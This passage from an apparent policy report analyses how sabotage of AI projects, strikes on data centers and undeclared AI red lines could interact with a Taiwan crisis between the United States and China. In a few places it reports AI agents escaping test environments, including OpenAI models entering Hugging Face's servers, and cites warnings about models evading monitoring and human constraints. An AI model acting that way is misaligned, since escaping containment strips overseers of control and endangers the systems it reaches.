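American planners have similar ideas, because the PLA borrowed many of its own from American practice. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, American forces attacked Iraqi radars, command posts and Baghdad's main telephone exchange. In 2013 the Pentagon published a summary of Air-Sea Battle, a concept for fighting an enemy that tries to keep American forces at a distance. The first of its three lines of effort was to disrupt the enemy's command, communications and sensor networks. The Pentagon dropped the name in 2015, and its current war plans are secret, but the United States would still have a military reason to attack these networks, because China would need them to aim missiles at American ships.

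The United States also prepares cyberattacks in peacetime. In a secret 2012 directive, which Edward Snowden leaked the following year, Obama told agencies to identify important foreign targets and maintain the ability to attack them. In 2018 Trump gave military commanders more freedom to conduct cyber operations.

These preferences make a crisis more dangerous because each side has reason to fear losing its sensors and communications first. The United States may be more exposed, since its forces depend on links across the Pacific, while China would be fighting close to home. But if Chinese commanders lost radar coverage of the strait, they might not be able to tell whether an American attack was coming.

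### How Chinese officers might interpret sabotage

If a Chinese AI project failed while American carriers were approaching Taiwan, and investigators found American code in its computers, a Chinese officer could easily connect the failure to the carriers' approach. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* quotes PLA authors who write that militaries plant hidden access in enemy networks so early that it is hard to determine "from which moment war begins". A 2017 text from China's National Defense University says that confrontation in cyberspace exists in peacetime, intensifies when war is near and often merges into war.

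Other Chinese writing points toward restraint. The Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* considers it unlikely that cyber reconnaissance would start a war. Yet the same book says that spying and attack use essentially the same methods and an operator can switch from one to the other by pressing a key. Liu Yangyue, a scholar at China's National University of Defense Technology, argues that governments do not automatically assume the worst after a cyberattack. Liu worries more about a third party's intrusion being discovered during a military operation. In 1998, for example, American officials feared that hackers in military logistics networks could disrupt a deployment against Iraq, but the hackers were three teenagers and their 20-year-old mentor.

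*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* found no evidence that the PLA had procedures to keep an enemy from mistaking PLA spying for preparation for an attack, or that it had thought much about the risk of misreading an enemy's spying in the same way. These findings are tentative because they date from 2020 and rely on public texts, some much older. The PLA may have learned a good deal since.

A careful officer could also see the theory as a reason to stay calm. The kind of opening attack it describes would hit radars, satellites and command links at about the same time. If only one company's training run failed and the military's networks were working normally, the most likely explanation would be that someone wanted to stop that project. Sabotage would look much more like the start of a war if it also disabled something the PLA used.

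The overlap between China's commercial AI and its military systems is growing. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests to deploy DeepSeek's models, and Reuters found demand for Huawei's AI chips among organizations affiliated with the PLA. Suppose the United States secretly altered a DeepSeek model to delay the company's research, and the PLA had already copied that model into a system for planning air defense. The officers responsible for that system would have no easy way to know whether Washington had meant to affect it too.

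AI could also affect this interpretation. In some requests, the PLA sought software that would combine news, social media and business data to forecast political tensions and other events. Probasco and colleagues warn that Washington may have to rethink how it sends signals if Beijing comes to rely on such tools. A forecasting system might detect reports of a failed data center and approaching carriers, but it would miss a private assurance that the sabotage concerned only AI. The PLA may be especially inclined to trust these systems because it doubts its own officers' judgment.

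In *China's Cyber Crisis Management*, Segal expects China to spy through cyberspace during a crisis and perhaps to use disruptive attacks as signals. Segal thinks China's approach makes such signals harder to read and could provoke an armed response. If China answered the sabotage with a cyberattack, an American president might therefore see it as the start of a war.

### Why leaders might not follow the doctrine

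Doctrine describes how officers want to fight once leaders have decided on war. In China, Xi and a few senior Communist Party figures would make that decision, and they would have to consider the economy, their hold on power and the risk of nuclear war. Political leaders often reject what their military planners prefer. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air strikes followed by an invasion, but President Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

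Alarm about hacking has not usually led to military force. In the late 1990s, Russian hackers stole information from American government networks, and the deputy secretary of defense told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". The government responded by breaking into Russian computers to gather intelligence. Chinese doctrine about striking first in cyberspace may likewise be a poor guide to what Xi would do about one damaged AI project.

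Still, doctrine influences which options the military has ready and how officers describe events to their leaders. Xi has voiced the same worry as the military textbooks, saying in a 2016 speech that a security risk can stay hidden in a network for years and implying that an intruder could activate it at any time. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* also doubts that the foreign ministry or other civilian agencies could veto a PLA cyber operation. Because the Central Military Commission has only one other active member, Xi may hear few competing explanations of a failed training run. Beijing also had a strong reason not to answer an intrusion with force when the PLA was weaker, but that reason has faded as the military balance has become more even.

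## Strikes on data centers and on the Chinese mainland

Iran is the only country known to have deliberately attacked commercial data centers from the air. Its strikes in March 2026 are good evidence of the damage a few drones can do to a data center, but much weaker evidence of what would follow an attack on Chinese or American soil. American planners have debated attacks on the Chinese mainland for years because of Taiwan, mostly without considering AI.

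### Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers

Iran launched the drones on March 1, 2026, within days of the start of a joint American and Israeli bombing campaign against it. They hit two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates directly, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain. According to Amazon, quoted in *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from fire-suppression systems caused further damage.

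Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that two of the three zones (groups of data centers) in Amazon's Emirates region went offline, badly impairing the region. Several large banks, two payment companies and the delivery app Careem had outages. Amazon expected slow repairs and told customers to move their work elsewhere. The disruption stayed local, whereas some of Amazon's past software faults affected services around the world.

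The case also shows that an attacker doesn't have to disable every zone. An attacker with an independent 50 percent chance of disabling each of three zones would disable at least two of them half the time.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because Amazon hosts American military work there. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a slightly different reason from Iran's Fars News Agency, which said Iran wanted to identify the role of such centers in supporting the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". Neither statement explains the direct hits in the Emirates. The American military reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to help identify targets in Iran. But an Air Force contractor quoted in Tom's Hardware said sensitive government work stays in facilities inside the United States. The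 strikes may therefore have done American forces little harm.

About a month later, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, and Iran declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets, according to the Modern War Institute. The Intercept (2026) asks whether the servers of companies that work closely with militaries are legitimate targets for bombing. Under the laws of war, an attacker may hit a civilian building if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. A cloud data center that processes targeting data could meet that test, but one training a model that is not yet in use probably could not.

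Iran's attack fits the view that war leads to strikes on data centers, but we can't conclude much else from it. Nothing suggests that Iran wanted to stop a frontier AI project. Because the United States was already bombing Iran, nobody can tell how Washington would have responded to the data center strikes alone. Iran also hit American property outside the United States, and it had no nuclear weapons. A peacetime strike on a data center in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would differ in all these respects.

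### Stokes's study and how the press reported it

*Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS study by Jacob Stokes, brought wide publicity to the idea of bombing Chinese data centers in September 2026. Stokes worked on national security in the Obama administration. His published recommendations were milder than many of the headlines suggested.

The recommendations, dated August 27, do not include strikes. Under them, Washington would run the scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. It would also track progress toward AGI, raise the subject in talks with Beijing, and prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first.

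*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the study as saying that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", whereas cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, from the French site Developpez.com, the study describes bombing as the most dangerous form of intervention and the one most likely to lead to war.

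At an online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the NSA and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He was asking them to prepare for a decision and did not recommend an attack. The South China Morning Post reported these remarks together with the study's discussion of preventive strikes, and much of the later coverage drew on its article.

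Some of that coverage omitted the distinction. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("mad proposal", 2026) said in its headline that the United States should bomb China's AGI data centers. A Chinese official who saw only such coverage could easily think an influential American had called for an attack.

The study gives reasons to doubt that a strike would be worthwhile. It argues that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, because a country would still have to turn it into wealth and military power. AGI may also, according to the study, arrive gradually and without outsiders noticing. If so, Washington might not know when to strike, and it would have other ways to respond afterward.

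William Hartung, an arms analyst at the nonprofit Project on Government Oversight, said that striking Chinese data centers over how China might use them in the future would be "the height of recklessness". His objection is strongest against an early strike on a project whose purpose is uncertain. It would be weaker if the United States had clear evidence of an imminent danger, but nobody has shown that American intelligence could get such evidence.

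Chinese commentators responded within days. The news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), acknowledged that a think tank's study is not American policy but said discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. According to WinFuture, Chinese state media compared the idea to terrorism.

Hu Xijin (2026), a former editor of the state-run Global Times, gave the harshest response in *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*. He wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war. He proposed attacking American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and hitting the United States itself with an intercontinental missile carrying a conventional warhead. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible.

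Hu, a retired journalist, noted that officials on both sides avoid discussing such scenarios in public. He said he wanted to make an American strike unthinkable. Neither his proposals nor Stokes's study is government policy. Still, the public argument went from an exercise to intercontinental missiles in only eight days, while Trump and Xi were preparing to meet.

### Why planners debate striking the mainland

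A war over Taiwan crosses the mainland-strike threshold when it extends to attacks on Chinese home territory. American commanders would have strong military reasons to cross it. An invasion fleet would load at mainland ports, and most of the aircraft, missiles and radars supporting it would also be on the mainland. If the United States did not strike them, China could keep attacking American ships and bases from relative safety.

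The main reason not to strike the Chinese mainland is the danger of nuclear war. Such strikes would also give Beijing a reason to attack American soil, and Japan might refuse to let American aircraft fly these missions from its bases.

Both countries observed limits of this kind during the Korean War. President Truman refused to let General Douglas MacArthur bomb bases in Manchuria, even though Chinese troops were fighting Americans in Korea. Communist aircraft largely left American bases in Japan alone. China had no nuclear weapons then, but its Soviet ally did.

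In the early 2010s, critics of Air-Sea Battle worried that its attacks on Chinese sensors and command networks would require strikes deep inside China. In 2012, T. X. Hammes, a retired Marine colonel, proposed an alternative called Offshore Control, in which the United States would cut off China's seaborne trade and stay out of Chinese airspace. This strategy would carry less risk of nuclear war, but it would work slowly and might not save Taiwan from a quick invasion.

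The best-known public wargames of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. For *The First Battle of the Next War* (2023), it simulated a 2026 invasion 24 times. Taiwan, the United States and Japan usually defeated the invasion but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Anti-ship missiles mattered a great deal, and American forces used up their best long-range ones within about a week. CSIS advised against planning to fly over the mainland because Chinese air defenses were too strong, attacks there would take too long to affect the battle, and the fight around Taiwan had to come first.

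Those games left out nuclear weapons. CSIS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology included them in 15 later games, published in 2024 as *Confronting Armageddon*. Chinese teams felt the most pressure to use nuclear weapons when their invasion was close to a defeat that could threaten the Communist Party's rule. The study concluded that the United States could achieve a favorable outcome but not total victory, and that it should offer Beijing a way to end the war without humiliation.

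RAND's *Denial Without Disaster* (2024) examined how American long-range strikes could help defeat an invasion without provoking nuclear use. It warned that the most effective attack might not be the safest, and advised the United States to build forces that could still stop an invasion if the president allowed only limited strikes on the mainland, or none.

Wargames can't predict what Xi or an American president would do, but these studies all conclude that any strike on the mainland has to help defend Taiwan enough to justify the nuclear risk. It is hard to justify an attack on an AI project by that standard.

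### When nuclear and conventional forces overlap

China keeps some of its nuclear and conventional forces close together. The DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and American forces might not be able to tell which kind a launcher had. If they attacked DF-26 launchers to protect Guam, they could destroy part of China's nuclear force by accident.

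The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argued in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) that a conventional American campaign could threaten China's nuclear forces in several such ways. Chinese leaders might then think the United States was trying to disarm them and consider using their nuclear weapons before they lost them. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found in *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019) that Chinese strategists were fairly sure a conventional war would not turn nuclear. This confidence would make them less likely to use nuclear weapons early, but it could also make them careless about the risk of escalation.

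China has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon says it is working toward the ability to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before enemy warheads land. Chinese officers would then have only minutes to work out what an incoming missile was aimed at.

This matters for AI because China is reportedly building large AI data centers in the same part of the country as most of its new missile silos. Hu's *胡锡进：美方是真急了* (2026) cites American press reports that the data centers are going into the thinly populated north and northwest. Since 2021 researchers have found three silo fields there, in Gansu, Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia, with about 300 silos altogether. Inner Mongolia's main cluster of data centers, near Hohhot, is roughly 300 kilometers from one of these fields. Hohhot is also about 400 kilometers west of Beijing, so an American attack from the Pacific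 could pass close to the capital. Chinese officers might have to guess whether the target was a data center, the silos or the country's leaders.

### A data center as a target on the mainland

An AI data center has little in common with the targets that American planners usually consider in a Taiwan war. The comparisons below are inferences, not findings from the wargames.

| Target on the mainland | Value in defending Taiwan | What Beijing might fear |
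|---|---|---|
| Port loading an invasion force | Immediate | Failure of the invasion |
| Missile launchers that can reach Guam | High | Loss of nuclear weapons |
| Radars and command posts | High | A larger attack to follow |
| Data center running military software | Some, if no other site can take over | Attacks on other civilian industry |
| Data center training a frontier model | Almost none | An attempt to end China's status as a great power, or an attack on nearby silos |

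A supporter of limited strikes could point out that destroying a training site would not disarm China or blind its commanders. The United States could hit one isolated building, perhaps with few deaths, and announce that it would hit nothing else. Such a strike might be less dangerous than attacking a DF-26 missile brigade.

But Beijing would have to believe the announcement. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. Washington blamed an outdated map, and few people in China accepted the explanation. It would be even harder to reassure Beijing about a deliberate attack on Chinese soil. If the United States bombed a port full of landing ships, Chinese leaders would understand why and could expect such attacks to stop if the invasion did. They would have no similar way to judge when attacks on AI laboratories would end.

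The danger would also depend on what had already happened. In a crisis short of war, a strike on a data center would be the first attack on the Chinese mainland, and American forces near Taiwan would be the obvious targets for retaliation. In a war where both sides had spared each other's territory, the strike would end that restraint without helping Taiwan. If the United States had already bombed Chinese ports, the strike would be a smaller step, but it would still spread the war from the coast to the interior and from military targets to civilian ones.

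A strike small enough to look limited might achieve little. By the earlier estimates, China will have about 3.8 million H100-equivalents of installed compute at the start of 2027 and will add another 2.3 million during the year if chip production continues. If the United States destroyed half of the existing stock, or 1.9 million, China could replace it with about ten months of new chips, provided it had buildings and power for them.

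The leading project could recover sooner. If it used a fifth of China's compute, about 760,000 H100-equivalents, and lost all of it in the attack, the government could restore the project to its former size by giving it 40% of the surviving chips. That would take time, since chips in scattered data centers do not easily work together, but probably much less than ten months.

To cause a longer delay, the United States would have to hit many more sites or keep bombing new ones, and China would have little reason to see such a campaign as limited. The main exception would be if a war had already stopped chip production in Taiwan. China would then add only about 0.9 million H100-equivalents a year, and replacing the lost half would take about two years. Strikes on data centers would therefore be more effective during a Taiwan war than before one, which could make them more tempting at the worst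 time.

American commanders might still object, because they would need long-range missiles and bombers to defend Taiwan, and CSIS's war games suggest that some of these weapons would run out quickly. An order to use them against an inland AI project would probably have to come from political leaders who feared the project more than the loss of Taiwan.

### Chinese strikes on American data centers

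China would find it harder to attack data centers in the United States with conventional weapons. It has no bases near the American mainland, and its bombers lack the range to reach most of it. American planners no longer consider their country safe, however. The Marathon Initiative (2023), a Washington think tank, treats conventional Chinese missile attacks on the homeland as an especially serious concern.

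The conventional intercontinental missile that Hu proposed would solve the problem of distance. He puts the cost at a few hundred million yuan (tens of millions of dollars), which he thinks China could easily afford. The Pentagon has said China may be exploring such weapons. But American satellites would detect the launch almost at once, and for about half an hour nobody in Washington could be sure the warhead was not nuclear.

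The United States has faced the same problem with one of its own weapons. In 2006 the Bush administration proposed putting conventional warheads on some Trident submarine missiles. Congress declined to fund the plan, largely because Russia might mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one.

A single missile could not destroy America's ability to retaliate, so a president could wait to see what it did before responding. Twenty missiles would be much more alarming, especially if some were heading toward American nuclear forces. Yet China might need that many, because a conventional warhead has to land far closer to its target than a nuclear one to destroy it. Beijing could announce that the warheads were conventional, but the president would have reason to doubt a government that had just attacked the country.

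China has few missiles that would clearly look non-nuclear, but it might not need missiles to attack a data center. A small drone attack would plainly be non-nuclear, and Iran's strikes suggest it could do serious damage. Kahn notes that much of the equipment a data center depends on stands outside, and that its fences and guards are meant to stop people on the ground. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to damage bombers at air bases, some of them thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. Some of the bombers could carry nuclear weapons, but Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack.

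Beijing could also attack American data centers in other countries, as Iran did. China has many conventional missiles that can reach Japan, and Hu lists American data centers in the Asia-Pacific among his first targets. Washington would be less likely to mistake such an attack for a nuclear strike on the United States. But a missile strike on an Amazon building near Tokyo would also be an attack on Japan, which the United States has promised to defend and whose bases American forces would probably need in a war over Taiwan.

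CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* proposes that Washington treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, but doesn't specify which companies are critical. It also recommends that the government respond with decisive force the first time this policy is tested. The policy might discourage attacks like Iran's, but if it failed to deter one during a Taiwan crisis, the president would be under pressure to respond to a damaged data center in Malaysia almost as forcefully as to one in Virginia.

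### Whether remote siting would help

Hendrycks and colleagues want large AI data centers built far from cities so that attacks on them do less harm to bystanders. The case for this is clear in Northern Virginia, where Defense.info counts more than 300 data centers in three counties, a short drive from the Pentagon and CIA headquarters. Officials who saw a missile heading toward one of those data centers could easily think they were the target. An attack on a remote site with its own power supply would probably kill fewer people and would not black out a city.

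Data centers far from cities can still be close to nuclear forces, which governments also put in remote places. Cheyenne, Wyoming, has several large data centers and, at the edge of the city, an Air Force base that controls 150 nuclear missiles. Google and Meta have data centers in Papillion, Nebraska, a few miles from the headquarters of US Strategic Command. OpenAI's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas, which also has one of the three bases due to receive the B-21, a new nuclear-capable bomber. A Chinese missile aimed at any of these data centers could look like an attack on American nuclear forces, just as an American strike near Hohhot could look like an attack on Chinese ones.

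A better rule would be to keep the largest training sites away from cities, missile fields, bomber bases and nuclear command posts. Both countries have enough land to do this, but companies choose sites mainly for cheap power and fast construction, and many of the largest are already being built.

Building data centers abroad would keep attacks on them off American soil, but the Gulf strikes show that foreign sites can be easier to reach, and an enemy may be more willing to attack them because the risk of nuclear retaliation seems lower. It would also move some of the danger to the host country. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that governments should decide which AI work can go in which countries, and under what conditions.

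Remote siting could also tempt an attacker, because Beijing or Washington might be more willing to strike a rival's project if it thought it could do so without killing many people. Siting would probably do the most to limit harm from sabotage of power supplies. It would do much less to reduce the danger of a missile strike, which would still hit the territory of a nuclear power, possibly while both sides were preparing to fight over Taiwan.

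## AI red lines alongside Taiwan red lines

A red line is an act that a state says it is ready to answer with force, or is believed to be. Beijing has had a red line on Taiwan in law since 2005, though the law is vague about exactly what would cross it. Neither Beijing nor Washington has announced one for AI. If fear of an AI project coincided with a crisis over Taiwan, each government would have to guess what the other would tolerate on both issues, and how its handling of one issue would affect the other issue.

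### What makes a red line work

In October 1950, during the Korean War, the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea. The warning was clear, and China could easily observe a crossing. But officials in Washington distrusted the ambassador and thought Zhou was bluffing. American troops crossed, and Chinese forces attacked them within weeks.

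A clear line also has drawbacks for the government that draws it. Opponents learn how far they can safely go, and the government is embarrassed if they cross the line and it does nothing. In 2012 President Obama called the use of chemical weapons in Syria a red line. A year later Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with nerve gas, and Obama accepted a deal to remove the weapons instead of ordering air strikes. The deal may have achieved more than bombing would have, but critics still cite the episode as proof that American threats are empty.

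Vague lines avoid some of these drawbacks. Pacific Forum, a policy institute in Hawaii, argues that Beijing's vague lines deter foreigners, who have to weigh the risk of crossing a line they cannot see. Beijing can also ease off without losing face. A commentary in the Taipei Times argues instead that American vagueness about Taiwan tempts China to test the boundaries. Both could be right, because an opponent that expects harsh punishment will stay well clear of a vague line, while one that expects little will keep advancing until something happens. Pacific Forum also attributes Beijing's success to enforcement.

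A government can also draw too many red lines. Roach warns in *China's Red Line Inflation Problem* that a long list of supposedly existential issues makes each warning easier to dismiss and leaves less to negotiate about.

### Beijing's line on Taiwan

China passed its Anti-Secession Law in March 2005, when Chen Shui-bian of the DPP was Taiwan's president. CSIS's *Anti-Secession Law* (2005) sets an English translation beside the Chinese text. Article 8 provides for "non-peaceful means" in three cases:

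- "Taiwan independence" forces bring about Taiwan's secession from China, under any name or by any means.
- Major incidents occur that would entail secession.
- No possibility of peaceful reunification remains.

The law doesn't define a major incident. The third condition has no deadline and could be met without anyone in Taiwan doing anything. The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Central Military Commission decide whether to use force, and report to the legislature's standing committee promptly afterward. It is also unclear whether the law requires force or only permits it. The English version uses "shall", but the character in the Chinese text, 得, usually means "may" in legal writing.

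The vagueness seems deliberate. The legal scholar Jacques deLisle, whose argument appears in The Republic of Agora (2024), thinks Beijing framed the law around preventing secession rather than achieving unification to keep its timetable ambiguous. A Small Wars Journal article (2025) warns that Beijing is widening what it counts as "Taiwan independence" and will probably use the law's loose terms to create a pretext for war. When the law was new, a writer in the Taipei Times (2005) worried that it might leave Chinese leaders without room to maneuver if Taiwan challenged the status quo. More than two decades without a war suggest that the law hasn't constrained them much.

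Later official statements have broadened the red line without making it more precise. Xi told the Communist Party's 2022 congress that China's refusal to renounce force was aimed at outside forces, which Article 8 doesn't mention, and a small number of separatists. According to CSIS's *Employing “Non-Peaceful” Means Against Taiwan*, Beijing cited the law in June 2024 when it announced 22 articles for punishing leaders and advocates of independence as criminals.

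The law's third condition might be stretched to cover AI, though the law does not mention it. If Chinese leaders believed that superintelligence would let the United States protect Taiwan forever, they could argue that peaceful unification had become impossible. No Chinese official appears to have made this argument.

### What Washington leaves unsaid

Washington's nearest equivalent is the Taiwan Relations Act, which makes it American policy to maintain the capacity to resist coercion that would jeopardize Taiwan's security or its social or economic system. The Act does not commit the United States to fight. A Chinese operation that ruined TSMC's production would arguably count as such coercion, but Washington has not said whether it would respond with force to sabotage that killed nobody.

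Presidents have made the American position harder to read. Joe Biden said four times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time officials said that policy had not changed. Small Wars Journal's *From Ambiguity to Flexibility* (2025) points out that strategic ambiguity is an informal label, not official policy, and that people who treat it as policy see only a choice between war and inaction. Xiang, in *On Taiwan, Trump reimagines strategic ambiguity to suit his own ends*, argues that Trump's mixed signals to Beijing and Taipei have turned stability in the strait into a bargaining chip. If so, Washington's support for Taiwan may depend on what else it wants from Beijing at the time, which could include concessions on AI.

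### The missing AI threshold

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American strategist Thomas Schelling described a child who has been told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, then stands up, then wades a little deeper, and the parent never finds the right moment to object. A country could build superintelligence in similarly small steps. The MAIM escalation ladder ranks attacks on a project by severity, but states have not agreed on which event would make the project itself intolerable.

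Suppose Chinese leaders put the harm to China from an American superintelligence at 100, and the harm from sabotaging it, including the risk of war, at 30. If the Americans built it in ten equally harmful steps, each step would add only 10, too little to justify an attack. Leaders who looked ahead would attack early, because stopping the whole project would prevent far more harm than the sabotage would cause. But they would have to be confident that the later steps were coming and that sabotage would prevent them. If an American company said it was only improving its coding assistant, they would have a reason to wait.

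A limit on the size of a training run would give a red line a specific number, but that number would soon be out of date. In 2023 the Biden administration required companies to report runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a rule Trump revoked in January 2025. As Epoch AI explains, better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required fell by two-thirds a year (an illustrative rate), then after two years a run just under the limit could match one that had previously needed nine times as much. A rival would also have trouble checking a run's size, because it can count buildings and power lines from space but cannot see how long the chips inside worked on one model.

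A threshold based on the automation of AI research would be closer to what MAIM's proponents fear, but it would be very hard to observe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence that no foreign government could expect to get openly. Even so, much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at METR and Anthropic remained uncertain. Anthropic then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, because it could help other AI developers go faster. Beijing would have even more trouble getting such evidence openly, since the evidence that might reassure it would also help Chinese companies catch up.

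Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. These figures would help outsiders follow a trend, but they would not show which point on it should alarm a government, and a government that suspected a secret project would have little reason to trust them. Chinese companies might cross the red line too. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

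### The limits proposed by OpenAI and Anthropic

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies keep people in control by agreeing on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

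They suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. If a model gives probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, its loss on that word is −ln *p*. The average loss over many words is *L*, and the perplexity is *e*<sup>*L*</sup>. A model with a perplexity of ten is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so lower perplexity means better prediction. A METR researcher calls perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using compute more efficiently (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

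Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practices tasks and learns from the results. Developers can also shift the number by changing how they train or test. And a cap on loss would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to advance. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, reproduces some of the figures, including scores on a capability index where higher is better.

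| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan prefers a combination of measures that also covers a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. This combination would be harder to game, but two governments in a crisis would have more trouble agreeing on whether anyone had crossed the line.

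Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders did not propose a first limit, an inspector or a penalty. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, which come from its internal code. Each company measures loss with its own code, so observers can compare how fast the figures fall but not the figures themselves.

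The proposal would let a company continue once it had shown that people could control its models. This creates a deeper problem for deterrence between states, because Beijing may be just as afraid of a superintelligence that Washington controls perfectly. Good safeguards would ease Beijing's fear of an accident but not its fear of American dominance.

### Whether Beijing would declare an AI red line

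The strongest evidence that Beijing might declare an AI red line is an essay published on November 16, 2026, in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal. Its author, writing as Qing Yuan, warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people did not intend and even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross and for AI to stay under human control. Qiushi's website repeated the warning on November 27.

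The essay doesn't say where those lines should be. Qing Yuan writes that AI's capabilities change too quickly for regulators to keep up, and that traditional tests cannot predict what advanced agents will be able to do. As jacquesthibs notes, the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's view and not a change of policy. Qing Yuan also condemns countries that put their own security above that of others. Beijing would find it awkward to endorse that criticism and then threaten to sabotage an American company.

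Other officials seem to have different worries. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a September essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who put deepfakes and influence operations first and did not mention extinction. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. A Chinese red line on superintelligence would support those calls.

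Beijing would also have to decide whether the line applied to Chinese companies. If it did, they might have to stop while they were behind, but if it applied only to American companies, other governments would see it as a demand for advantage. Beijing could avoid this choice by basing its demand on a particular accident. After OpenAI models broke out of a test in July 2026 and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, a commentary on Qiushi's website cited the incident as evidence that the United States pays too little attention to safety. A worse accident could let China demand, on everyone's behalf, that one American project stop, without defining a general threshold.

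Beijing may already have a red line that covers sabotage of its AI projects. In November 2024 Xi gave Biden a list of four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's political system, and its right to development. Chinese officials could easily say that sabotaging a Chinese AI project crossed the last of these. China would then have a declared reason to retaliate, without having declared any limit on its own sabotage of American projects.

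### Four ways the disputes could affect each other

If Beijing privately demanded a pause in an American training run while Chinese ships were exercising near Taiwan, and Washington agreed in order to calm things down, Chinese planners might conclude that Washington would also accept inspections of ships bound for the island. Washington would be most likely to lose credibility this way if the concession were public and the next demand came soon. Scholars disagree about how much backing down damages credibility. Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by their opponent's current power and interests, not by whether it backed down before. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in 2015 that countries that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. A pause would look less like a concession if the company had its own reasons for it. For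 example, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped a test environment.

A threat about AI could also look like a move on Taiwan. If Washington warned that it would disable a data center in Inner Mongolia while two American carriers were approaching the strait, Chinese commanders might expect attacks on the mainland and disperse their missile launchers. Washington could then take the dispersal as preparation for an invasion. In 1962, John F. Kennedy similarly suspected that Soviet missiles in Cuba were partly meant to put pressure on Berlin. Such misreadings are more likely when the same forces would be used in both disputes and the threat does not name the project that provoked it.

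Leaders could also run out of responses short of force. For example, Washington might answer a ruined training run by sanctioning Chinese banks and releasing the arms package Trump has held back. If Chinese coast guard ships started inspecting vessels near Taiwan a week later, the president would already have used the strongest peaceful measures, and the main choices left would be to escort merchant ships or accept the inspections. The danger is greatest when the two crises come close together and the government responds strongly to the first. Officials could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which measures to save for Taiwan.

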